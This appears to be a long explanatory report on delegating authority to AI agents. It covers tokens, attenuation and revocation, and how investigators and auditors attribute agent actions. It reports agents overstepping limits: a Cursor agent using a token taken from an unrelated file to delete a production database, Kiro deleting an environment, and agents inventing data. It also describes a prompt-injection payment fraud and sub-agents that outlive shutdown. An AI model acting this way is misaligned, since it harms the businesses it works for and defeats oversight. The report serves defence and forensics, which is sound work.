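Information that a service ignores when a payment is made may still become evidence later. Chhaya, who sent *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026, argues that if people can log something, they will use it in an audit. Because the standard does not require a signature on each step of a delegation, a compromised agent can in some circumstances obtain a validly signed token that records a delegation that never happened. Chhaya derived this from the text of the standard and does not report an actual attack. The possibility is still a reason to compare the names in a token with the authorization server's own records before blaming anyone.

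Nested claims also leave out the terms of each delegation. "Act" captures only each actor's identity (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*), so the token above does not show whether the assistant passed on all of its permissions or only some. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the path across several exchanges. It proposes six ways of doing so, including disclosing the full chain, part of it or only the actor. Both proposals are drafts from June 2026.

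### How limits combine

The usual principle for passing on permissions is attenuation: each step in a chain may narrow authority but never widen it. *SARC* expresses this as an intersection of sets. If A₀ is the set of actions that the person permits and A₁ to Aₖ are the sets permitted to each agent in turn, the agent at step k may perform only the actions in

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ.

Adding an agent can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it. If nothing remains, the work must stop, as it would if an assistant that could only read invoices passed a job to an agent that could only release payments.

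Suppose Dana lets the assistant make payments of up to $500, and the assistant asks the finance agent to make a payment without mentioning a limit. The first set contains all payments up to $500 and the second contains all payments of any size. Their intersection is all payments up to $500, so the $48,000 payment is out of bounds. A system that looks only at the most recent permission gets a different answer:

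| Limit stated at the second step | Correct limit, by intersection | Limit if the service reads only the second step |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | $200 |
| None | $500 | None |
| $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 |

The mistake is easy to miss in testing, because the result is still right when the second agent states a lower limit. To get the other cases right, either the service must receive the limits from every step or the authorization server must copy the strictest limit into each new token.

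Intersection does not control totals, so an agent with a limit of $500 per payment could still send the fraudster $48,000 in 96 payments. If $500 was meant to be the whole budget, an agent could give two sub-agents a $500 limit each, and together they could spend $1,000 without either exceeding its permission. *Authorization Architectures* identifies such aggregate limits as one of the main unsolved problems. To enforce them, a company needs a running total shared across agents, as it would for employees with purchasing cards.

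Some limits are also hard to apply further down the chain. Suppose the company forbids payments to suppliers whose bank details changed in the past week. A payment agent that sees only an account number and an amount cannot tell whether a payment breaks this rule. *SARC* proposes that the company check the rule at the last point in the chain where the necessary information is available. Without such a check, one agent can evade a restriction by handing the work to another that cannot apply it, which *SARC* calls constraint laundering.

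### Tokens that can only get narrower

Some tokens have attenuation built in. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe two designs, macaroons and Biscuit, in which anyone holding a token can add restrictions but nobody can remove them. A macaroon does this with a chain of codes:

1. The issuer combines the token's ID with a secret key to produce a code: c₀ = HMAC(key, ID). HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key.
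2. To add the restriction "at most $500", the holder uses the old code as the key for a new one: c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "at most $500").
3. The holder passes on the ID, the restriction and c₁, but keeps c₀ private.
4. The accounting system, which knows the issuer's key, recalculates the codes from the beginning. If the last one matches, the system checks that the payment satisfies every restriction.

A finance agent that received this token could add its own limits but could not remove the $500 limit, because it would need c₀ to make the remaining codes match. Biscuit does the same with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without knowing the issuer's secret.

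These tokens are close to Hardy's capabilities, because a token restricted to "read Dana's unpaid invoices" both identifies what the agent may use and carries the permission to use it. But somebody has to add the restriction. If the assistant forwards its original token instead, as Dana's did, the finance agent receives all of the assistant's permissions.

### Chains that cross between companies

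So far, a single company has run the agents, the authorization server and the accounting system. Now suppose Dana's agent places an order through a supplier's agent, which books a delivery with a haulier. The haulier may never have dealt with Dana's employer, but it has to decide whether to trust a chain of agents that began there.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft for an IETF working group, lists ten requirements for this situation without proposing a particular technology. The haulier should be able to verify that each step in the chain narrowed the authority it received, and that no agent replaced Dana's name with another. It should also check separately whether the agent may perform this kind of action and whether Dana is entitled to the specific thing the action affects. Checking only the agent's permission allows a confused deputy.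 Giving the agent all of Dana's permissions addresses the second check, but then anyone who compromises the agent can do everything she can.

Reece also wants the haulier to decide without contacting Dana's employer about each request. Such calls take time, fail when the employer's server is down and notify the employer whenever its agent acts. The haulier therefore needs a copy of the employer's public key. Getting the key has technical solutions, but confirming that it belongs to the employer requires some initial trust. The two companies can then rely on that first check in later dealings.

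A more limited solution is closer to becoming a standard. In IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), an agent gets a signed grant from its own company's authorization server and exchanges it at the other company's server for a token that works there. Each exchange passes along the information about identity and authority. IESG's *Last Call* (2026), a notice from the group that approves internet standards, invited final comments by 11 May, and the July version of the proposal was still a draft. The approach suits companies that already have reason to trust each other's servers. In Reece's harder case, the companies have made no such arrangement.

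### Cancelling authority in mid-task

A person may change their mind while agents are still working. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiations, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above the new one. The seller then has a deal that looks valid, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

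The obvious remedy is to recheck the agent's authority at every important action. Reid and colleagues also suggest a confirmation step before a deal becomes final and a cooling-off period after it. In longer chains, *SARC* requires that cancelling authority at one level also cancel it at every level below, which token exchange does not do automatically.

Tokens are harder to cancel when services check authority without contacting the issuer. Services can keep a local list of cancelled tokens, but a token cancelled after the last update may keep working until the next one. If the accounting system updated its list every ten minutes, that might take almost ten minutes, but the finance agent took three seconds to change the bank details and send the money. Reece would have each service set a maximum age for its list and refuse requests once the list is older than that. A short maximum brings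 back much of the dependence on the issuer that local checking was meant to avoid.

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after somebody shuts down their supervisor. If Dana had closed the assistant at 10:41, the finance agent could still have made the payment in her name at 10:42. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervisor pass its shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that sub-agents shut down automatically after a set time in case the signal never arrives. Short-lived tokens also give some protection, because a forgotten sub-agent eventually loses its access.

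### What happens when an attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker completely controls what an agent's model produces, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. The attacker may try to misuse a confused deputy, reuse a stolen token, acquire extra permissions or exploit a compromised sub-agent that has too much access. They derive eight requirements from these four threats.

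They first built a simple system to represent common practice, in which agents share one broad token and the model decides what is permissible. All four attacks succeeded. They then examined three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with MCP's rules for authorization. This is how they rated the default arrangements:

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
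|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | No | Partly |
| Narrow authority at each step | No | No |
| Tie each token to one program | No | Partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Pass on cancellations promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | No | No |
| Make access decisions outside the model | No | Partly |

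Dantuluri and Sundi based these ratings on different kinds of evidence. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of a live model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification. The paper also treats MCP inconsistently. Its assessment of existing standards puts replacing keys and passing on cancellations outside MCP's scope, but its framework ratings give MCP partial credit for both. The main finding about the frameworks is still plausible, because none of them is presented as an authorization system. It is also consistent with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit of LangGraph.

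Real MCP servers may fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which covered 7,973 live servers. More than 40% offered tools without authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

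Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed nine existing standards and token designs and found that none meets all eight requirements, so they combined several in a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. At each step, the broker issues a short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only for the agent receiving it. The broker also checks every tool call without using the model, and records the chain of delegation.

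The broker stopped all four attacks, resisted eleven attempts to defeat its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 in the simulated company when agents shared a broad token. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is too short a delay to justify leaving it out.

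The 1.5 figure follows from the simulation's design, because the broker permits only the actions in the sub-task and the simulated sub-tasks contained an average of 1.5 actions. The more useful result is that the damage does not increase as the company grows. Dantuluri and Sundi built both the default system and the broker, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not yet tested the broker with a live model or inside the frameworks they studied.

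The paper also reports that the broker "blocked" the confused deputy, a threat it defines as an authorised agent put to a use that nobody intended. But a broker that checks only permissions can stop such a use only when it falls outside the agent's permissions. If Dana had delegated all her usual work, including payments, the broker would have allowed the $48,000 payment as within scope.

### Whether a complete chain settles responsibility

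Suppose Dana's company had met all these requirements, so that each agent had its own identity, each step had a valid signature, stolen tokens didn't work and nobody could alter the log. The company might then expect to find the responsible person by following the chain back. *SARC* makes a similar claim when it lists non-repudiation among the benefits of recording the full chain, meaning that nobody can attribute an action to a person who did not authorise the chain behind it.

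Such a record would show that Dana's account delegated authority to the assistant, that the assistant delegated it to the finance agent, and that the finance agent made the payment. It could also rule out a stolen token and show what limits applied at each step. The investigator would know which programs to examine and which people to question.

But the chain would end with Dana. The fraudster would not appear in it, because they only supplied text and never held any authority to pass on. Every signature would be just as valid as if Dana had asked for the payment herself. She authorised the chain by connecting the assistant and accepting its scope, so *SARC*'s rule would permit attributing the payment to her. The chain cannot show whether she intended the payment or an injection caused it, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as the email and a record of what Dana asked for.

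Reece states that the draft's requirements restrict what an agent may do but do not prevent it from misusing authority it legitimately holds, for example because of prompt injection. They also depend on the agent having no other way to reach the service. If the finance agent could also use Dana's open browser session, it might hold a valid delegation but make the payment with her cookie instead. The delegation chain would still verify, even though the agent had not used it to make the payment.

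One answer is to include more evidence of intent in the chain. Reece proposes that organisations be able to require a person's approval for certain actions at the time they happen. Each approval would cover one specific action and its details, and an agent could use it only once. If Dana had approved a payment of $48,000 to a particular account, she could hardly deny authorising it. She might still have misunderstood what she saw, or the fraudster might have deceived her too. And if the agent were working with her own credentials, no record could prove that Dana, rather than the agent, had given the approval.

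Narrow delegation also makes a chain more informative. If Dana had allowed the assistant only to read unpaid invoices, no valid chain could have led from that permission to a payment, so a payment in her name would have pointed to a fault or a break-in. When a token covers all her usual work, a valid chain is consistent with almost anything she or her agents might have done that morning. Even with a narrow chain, how the company, its bank and its software suppliers should divide the loss would depend on the duties each had.

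## Working out who did what after an incident

Dana's employer discovers the fraud when the real supplier asks why nobody has paid its invoice. The accounting system's log gives the company one fact to start from: at 10:42:19, someone or something used a valid credential for Dana's account to release $48,000. Five explanations fit that entry:

1. Dana made the payment herself.
2. Dana told an agent to make it.
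3. An agent chose to make it, although nobody had asked.
4. Text planted in something an agent read caused it to make the payment.
5. A thief used a stolen credential.

Working out who did what means choosing between these five explanations. A record helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. The log entry doesn't help, because the accounting system would have written the same line in every case.

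The explanations can also overlap. A dishonest clerk could email hidden instructions to her own mailbox and then blame a prompt injection, and a thief could give a stolen token to their own agent.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

An investigator usually needs several kinds of record. In this table, the "host" is whoever controls the computer or cloud account the agent runs on.

| Record | Question it helps answer | Usual weakness |
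|---|---|---|
| The person's prompts | Did the person ask for this? | The host can edit or delete them |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the agent send this request? | Some agent software keeps none, and the host can alter them |
| Material the agent read | Did planted text suggest the action? | The software may not save the exact text the model received |
| Approvals | Did a person confirm this action? | There are none if the agent runs without approval steps |
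| Device and network data | Did the request come from the person's browser, the agent's server or somewhere else? | An agent on the person's own computer shares its device and address |
| Token issue times | Which program obtained the token, and when? | The service may not log which token each request used |
| The model provider's logs | What did the model receive and produce? | The provider must agree to search them, and may keep them only for a limited time |

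The host usually can't alter the records that the service, the login server and the model provider keep. But the service's and login server's records show little about why an agent acted. The prompts and tool calls show much more, but they are often held by the host, who may be the suspect.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined which records survive on a real system. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, had it carry out a series of actions, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. The best evidence was the session transcript, which contained the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and results, and any reasoning text the model's provider returned. For messages sent through Telegram, it also included the sender's name and user ID.

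The transcript is an ordinary file in the user's home directory, so anyone who controls the account can probably change it. OpenClaw keeps a separate log that also lists tool calls, and a call that appears there but not in the transcript suggests tampering. But when OpenClaw starts up, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old. A company that discovers a fraud a week later may therefore delete the log it needs for this check by restarting the agent to see what happened.

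OpenClaw also does not save the full text the model was given when it chose an action. The agent's memory files and settings may have changed since then, and repeating the request may not reproduce the behaviour. For example, when Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw could either create a scheduled job or edit a file of periodic tasks.

Even an intact transcript can misidentify who gave an instruction. When an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from the user, although the first agent wrote them. An investigator who has only the sub-agent's transcript might conclude that a person gave the instructions.

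Other agent software leaves less evidence. An earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems, recovered no structured records of tool calls, according to Gruber and Hilgert. One remedy is to keep records where the agent cannot reach them. Stojan quotes Jai Dargan, head of the identity company Hydden, as saying that only an append-only record of this kind survives "an actor that edits its own tracks".

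Once the investigator has collected the records, Gruber and Hilgert suggest placing each action on a scale: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is indeterminate. The last category is useful because it lets an investigator admit that the records don't show where the action came from. But the scale has no category for actions caused by planted text, so an investigator would need to add one for a case like Dana's.

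### When victim and agent belong to different organisations

Dana's employer can examine its own agents, but a company attacked by someone else's agent has much less information. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the victim can see the agent's actions, accounts and network traffic, but not which provider's model the agent runs on. The provider has logs that link each model call to a customer account, but it has no efficient way to find the relevant session.

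One example is a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. The two investigations had to be connected before it became clear that OpenAI's agent was responsible.

Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive string, such as the made-up reference code "RMA-7T4Q19", in something the agent is about to read. The model's provider then searches its logs from a narrow time window for that string. If the agent's operator might filter out such codes, the investigator can instead use features that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. In tests where nobody tried to evade detection, the simple codes worked almost perfectly.

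The method works only if the agent is still active and the provider cooperates, and it does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. It identifies the account behind the agent but does not show whether the account's holder wanted the action.

### PocketOS: a token for web domains deletes a database

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database that the company's customers depended on. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

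The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume, which contained the production database, in nine seconds.

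Attribution was unusually easy here. Crane and Railway agree that the agent sent the request and that nobody had told it to delete anything, so the third explanation fits. Railway's records alone could hardly have established this. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the request was authenticated and that the system treated it like any command from a developer or an automated script. If Crane had not been able to question the agent and review its actions, it would have been reasonable to suspect a thief with a copy of the token.

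Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, for a single workspace, project or environment, and that the token involved had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

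Both have a point. Railway's narrower tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions limits on particular operations only for apps that log in through OAuth. So a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume, even if Crane had wanted it only for managing domains. A token restricted to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion, but Crane could not have used it to manage the live domains.

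Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules. He also blamed Railway for allowing a deletion without confirmation, issuing such powerful tokens and storing backups in the same volume as the data. He left the model's responsibility for a later post. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Cooper added that the agent had used an old part of Railway's API, which lacked the delay on deletions used elsewhere.

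Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo this kind of deletion, and after the incident Railway added the same delay to its API. It also restored PocketOS's data from separate disaster backups. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement at the time.

Later retellings introduced errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key, but both Crane and Railway describe a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, while Leib describes Cursor as Railway's own editor. Crane treats Anthropic, Cursor and Railway as separate companies. Anyone who relied on these articles could blame the wrong company or look for the wrong credential.

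### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated "every principle" in its instructions. Crane presented this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

Parts of the reply are easy to check. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the earlier conversation would show whether that was true. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands, which Crane says is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own rules. The claim that it "guessed" is harder to check because it describes how the model reached its decision. When the model wrote its reply, it could draw on the record of its commands and a question from an unhappy user. It could have written the same confession if something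 other than a guess had led it to delete the volume.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) suggests that a fluent confession is no sign of accuracy. The study asked six leading models the question in its title. After learning the right answer, the models explained their mistakes. One model was especially self-critical, using a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, but it was also the model that the bias influenced most. The study concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a readout of how the model made its judgement.

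However, models can have some knowledge of themselves. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would behave in altered circumstances. The models' behaviour changed during training, and their predictions matched the new behaviour better than they matched the fixed answers used to train them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that a model learned a behaviour well before it learned to report it faithfully. The paper also proposes a test of whether a report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause inside the model.

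That test might eventually make an agent's account more useful as evidence. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a customer like PocketOS does not normally have for a commercial model.

Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence than an explanation it wrote afterwards, because the outcome could not have influenced the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the reasoning summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, comprehensive and insightful. They also warn that several providers return only summaries of their models' reasoning, and that models often omit cues that shaped their answers. An investigator can use either kind of text for leads, such as which file to open or which rule to look up, but should confirm each claim from other records.

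### "User error" or "agent error"?

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour interruption affected a system that customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers also had not obtained the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

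In a published reply titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and wrote that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon had already told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

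Both "user error" and "agent error" fit these facts. A person had too much access and nobody else reviewed the change, but the agent, Kiro, also chose a destructive way of solving the problem. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the broad permissions would have done no harm that day if it had chosen a better action. Finding one cause therefore does not rule out the other.

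Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. Gizmodo, a technology news site, agreed but pointed out that no person had. The possibility of human error shows that the permissions were dangerous, but not that the agent's involvement was a coincidence. To show that, Amazon would need evidence that engineers with the same access make this choice about as often as Kiro does. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

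The evidence for "agent error" is also incomplete, because the newspaper does not report exactly what the engineer asked Kiro to do. Deleting and recreating an environment can be a sensible repair if nobody is using it. If the engineer had requested or approved the deletion, the second explanation would fit better than the third.

The record of approvals could settle this. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do. So it matters whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment, whether the engineer approved, and whether someone had turned off the authorisation requests. Amazon's internal review of the outage may contain the answers, but Amazon didn't address these questions in its public reply.

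Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. The newspaper reported two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Outsiders have little way to check either account, because the newspaper's main sources are anonymous and Amazon has a commercial reason to defend Kiro, which it sells to customers.

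The PocketOS incident can also be blamed on either the user or the agent. Crane stored a powerful token where an agent could find it, and the agent took it from an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume. Cooper's description of a "rogue" AI with a fully permissioned token includes both explanations. But "user error" is a weaker explanation here than in the Kiro case. Crane says he did not know what the token could do, and nobody had given it to the agent for this task, whereas Kiro was using permissions its operator had allowed.

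An incident report should state separately who or what chose the action and what made it possible. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would make sense whether the engineer or the agent made the mistake, because a reviewer can catch either.

### How widespread the problem is

PocketOS and Kiro are two of many reported cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report for the data-security company Cyera, draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The sources included the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions among practitioners. Halamish and Tokarev cleaned and sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 verified cases of damage by agents that were relevant to businesses,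 including 188 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

The collection includes 65 cases of deleted data or code, 30 of disrupted services, 23 in which an agent quietly corrupted or invented data, and 19 of financial loss. In one, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close a single cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, into another trading account. In another, a loop in a data-processing agent made 2.3 million calls to an outside service over a weekend. Incidents became much more frequent from December 2025, after only 27 from January to November. More people were using agents by then, but people may also have become more likely to report incidents.

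The totals may be unreliable. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and match neither the 188 nor the 344. Many cases also rest on one person's report. Classifying an incident as "no attacker" requires ruling out prompt injection and theft, and public reports seldom contain the records needed to do that. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that the trigger was unclear in one of their examples, in which Claude Code created a cloud project and a billing arrangement. They also attribute the AWS outage to an agent's autonomous decision and leave out Amazon's reply.

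The current version of Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* acknowledges that the collection favours incidents dramatic enough for somebody to report, so quiet errors are probably undercounted. Cyera also gains from concern about such incidents. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a Cyera series that promotes the launch of its product Agent Guardian. The 188 cases are good evidence that agents cause many kinds of damage without any sign of an attacker, but they can't show how often this happens per agent or per task.

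In the Arkose Labs survey mentioned earlier, only 26% of leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent's role in such an incident. Stevenson's *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident* reports that 57% of organisations had no formal controls for governing agents. Arkose surveyed people in security, fraud, identity and AI roles across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region in February 2026, according to the same article.

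Arkose gives a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, which puts the true figure between about 20% and 32% if the respondents were typical. The survey measured confidence, so some of the 26% who were confident might fail in a real investigation, and some of the others might succeed. The result is still plausible, because proving that an agent caused an incident means ruling out both the person whose credential it used and anyone who might have stolen that credential.

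### The evidence in Dana's case

Suppose the company acts quickly and every record has survived. The investigator finds the following:

| Record | Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Device and network data | Both requests came from the finance agent's server | Dana did not make the payment in her browser |
| Tool calls | The finance agent made two calls that match the log entries | A thief using a copied token elsewhere is unlikely |
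| Dana's prompt | She asked for a summary of unpaid invoices | She did not tell the agent to pay |
| Approvals | There are none | Nobody confirmed the change or the payment |
| Material the agent read | An email from outside contains hidden instructions and a bank account number | Planted text may have caused the payment |
| Token issue time | The accounting system issued the token when Dana connected the assistant | Little, because a thief could have copied that token later |

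The account number in the email is the strongest clue. If it matches the one in the payment and appears nowhere else in the company's files, the finance agent almost certainly got it from the email, through the assistant. An agent acting on its own initiative would have had no way to get the fraudster's account number.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) separates the questions of where a value like this came from, which policy an action rested on, and how a failure spread. These questions need different evidence even when they are about the same action. Dana's prompt, for example, is the best evidence of what she wanted, but it doesn't show where the account number came from.

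An investigator who looked only at the finance agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that Dana ordered the payment. If the agent's software labels messages as OpenClaw does, its transcript will show an instruction from "the user" to change the bank details and pay. The accounting log also shows Dana's name. Only the assistant's transcript shows that she asked for a summary and that the assistant wrote the instruction.

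If the investigator has all the records, prompt injection is by far the best explanation. The investigator should still check whether Dana had any connection with the sender, because she could have arranged for the email herself. The dispute over whether this was "user error" or "agent error" would also remain, because Dana had accepted a scope that included payments and the agents had followed a stranger's instructions.

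The company may not discover the fraud until the records are gone. Suppliers often give customers thirty days to pay, so the real supplier might not complain until a month after the fraud. By then, an agent with OpenClaw's settings would have deleted its logs, and somebody might have cleared the assistant's old conversations. The company would be left with the email, the payment and Dana's word that she had asked only for a summary. The email would show that a fraudster had tried to trick an agent, but the company could not rule out that Dana had worked with the fraudster and told the agent to pay.

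## What auditors require of an agent's records

Unlike an incident review, which looks for the cause of a problem, an audit usually starts when nothing has gone wrong. The auditor examines a company's controls, meaning the rules and technical checks it applies to its own work, to see whether they would show who acted. Dana's company could therefore fail an audit even in a year without fraud, because nobody there can tell which payments under her name she made herself.

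An auditor could test in an afternoon whether the company's records distinguish Dana's actions from her agent's. Dana makes one small payment in her browser and has her agent make another. A colleague who did not watch then tries to tell from the records which payment was which. If the colleague can't, the company finds out before it loses $48,000 that a future investigation would have the same problem.

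Auditors mostly compare a company's practices with written rules. Many of those rules were written before AI agents, on the assumption that each account belongs to one person, but an agent using a person's login does not violate all of them.

### The US government's control catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls for US federal systems, though private organisations can also adopt them. One control, AU-2, covers which events to log and requires an organisation to explain why its choice would be adequate for investigating incidents.

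IA-2, the control on identifying users, requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and "associate that unique identification with processes acting on behalf of those users". Users are employees and people with similar status, such as contractors, and a process is a running program, so an agent counts as a process, not a user. An agent on Dana's login passes this control because the accounting system associates everything the agent does with Dana. IA-2 does not require the agent to have its own name. This wording is still current, as *Identification and Authentication*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, gives the same text for release 5.2.0 of the catalogue.

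AU-3 is harder to pass. It lists six things that an audit record must establish, and the accounting system's entry for the $48,000 payment covers only some of them:

| What the record must establish | Entry for Dana's payment |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Release payment |
| When it occurred | 10:42:19 |
| Where it occurred | Missing |
| Source | Missing |
| Outcome | Not stated |
| Identity of any individuals, subjects or entities associated with it | Dana only |

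NIST suggests network addresses for the location, and "user or process identifiers" for the source and the identities. The entry omits the finance agent, which is plainly an entity associated with the payment, though a lenient auditor might take the "or" to mean that Dana's name is enough for both the source and the identities. The company could fix this by logging the network address and an identifier for the program, if the accounting system receives one.

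The company most clearly failed AC-6, the least-privilege control, which limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access their assigned tasks require. Dana's assistant needed to read invoices, but its token also let it edit supplier records and release payments. An auditor could find this by comparing the token's scope with the assistant's job, without looking at any logs.

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and tailor controls for a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's web page (renamed on 20 October 2026), lists overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems, but both are still proposals. Only the overlay for predictive AI has reached the outline stage, in January 2026. NIST is also working on agent identity, most recently in an October blog post, Booth's *Design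 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). For now, an auditor who applies SP 800-53 to Dana's agents has to interpret the general text.

### Payment cards and health records

Requirement 8.2.2 of PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment card data, restricts shared accounts and credentials. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* permits sharing only in exceptional circumstances. Schellman, a firm that assesses companies against the standard, lists the conditions. A company must limit the sharing to the time needed, document a business reason and get management's explicit approval. It must also confirm each person's identity before giving them access, and be able to attribute every action to an individual user.

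An agent's use of Dana's password every morning is not an exceptional circumstance. The company therefore breaks the rule if a person can "share" a credential with a program, but complies if only people count, because Dana is then the account's sole user. The rule's purpose favours the stricter reading. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that unique identification lets organisations hold individuals accountable for what they do, and they can't do that with a log that mixes Dana's payments with her agent's.

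An access token improves the company's position somewhat, because Dana doesn't share her password and the agent has a separate credential. But if the log still shows only "Dana", the company has followed the rule on sharing without achieving its purpose. A related requirement, 8.6.1, deals with people who log in through accounts meant for programs, whereas Dana's agent is a program working through an account meant for a person.

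The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires healthcare organisations to assign each user a "unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". It defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. In the telemedicine example described earlier, an agent logged in to a portal with a physician's credentials. The portal had presumably assigned the physician a unique name, as the rule requires, but it could not use that name to tell whether the physician or the agent had opened a record, because both used it.

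The Security Rule also requires procedures to verify the identity of anyone seeking access to health records. The agent in effect claimed to be the physician, and the portal accepted the claim. This seems a more serious problem than the one under the rule on unique names, though the portal's operator could argue that the physician was seeking access through a tool. The rule long predates tools that can choose on their own which records to open.

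### Non-repudiation

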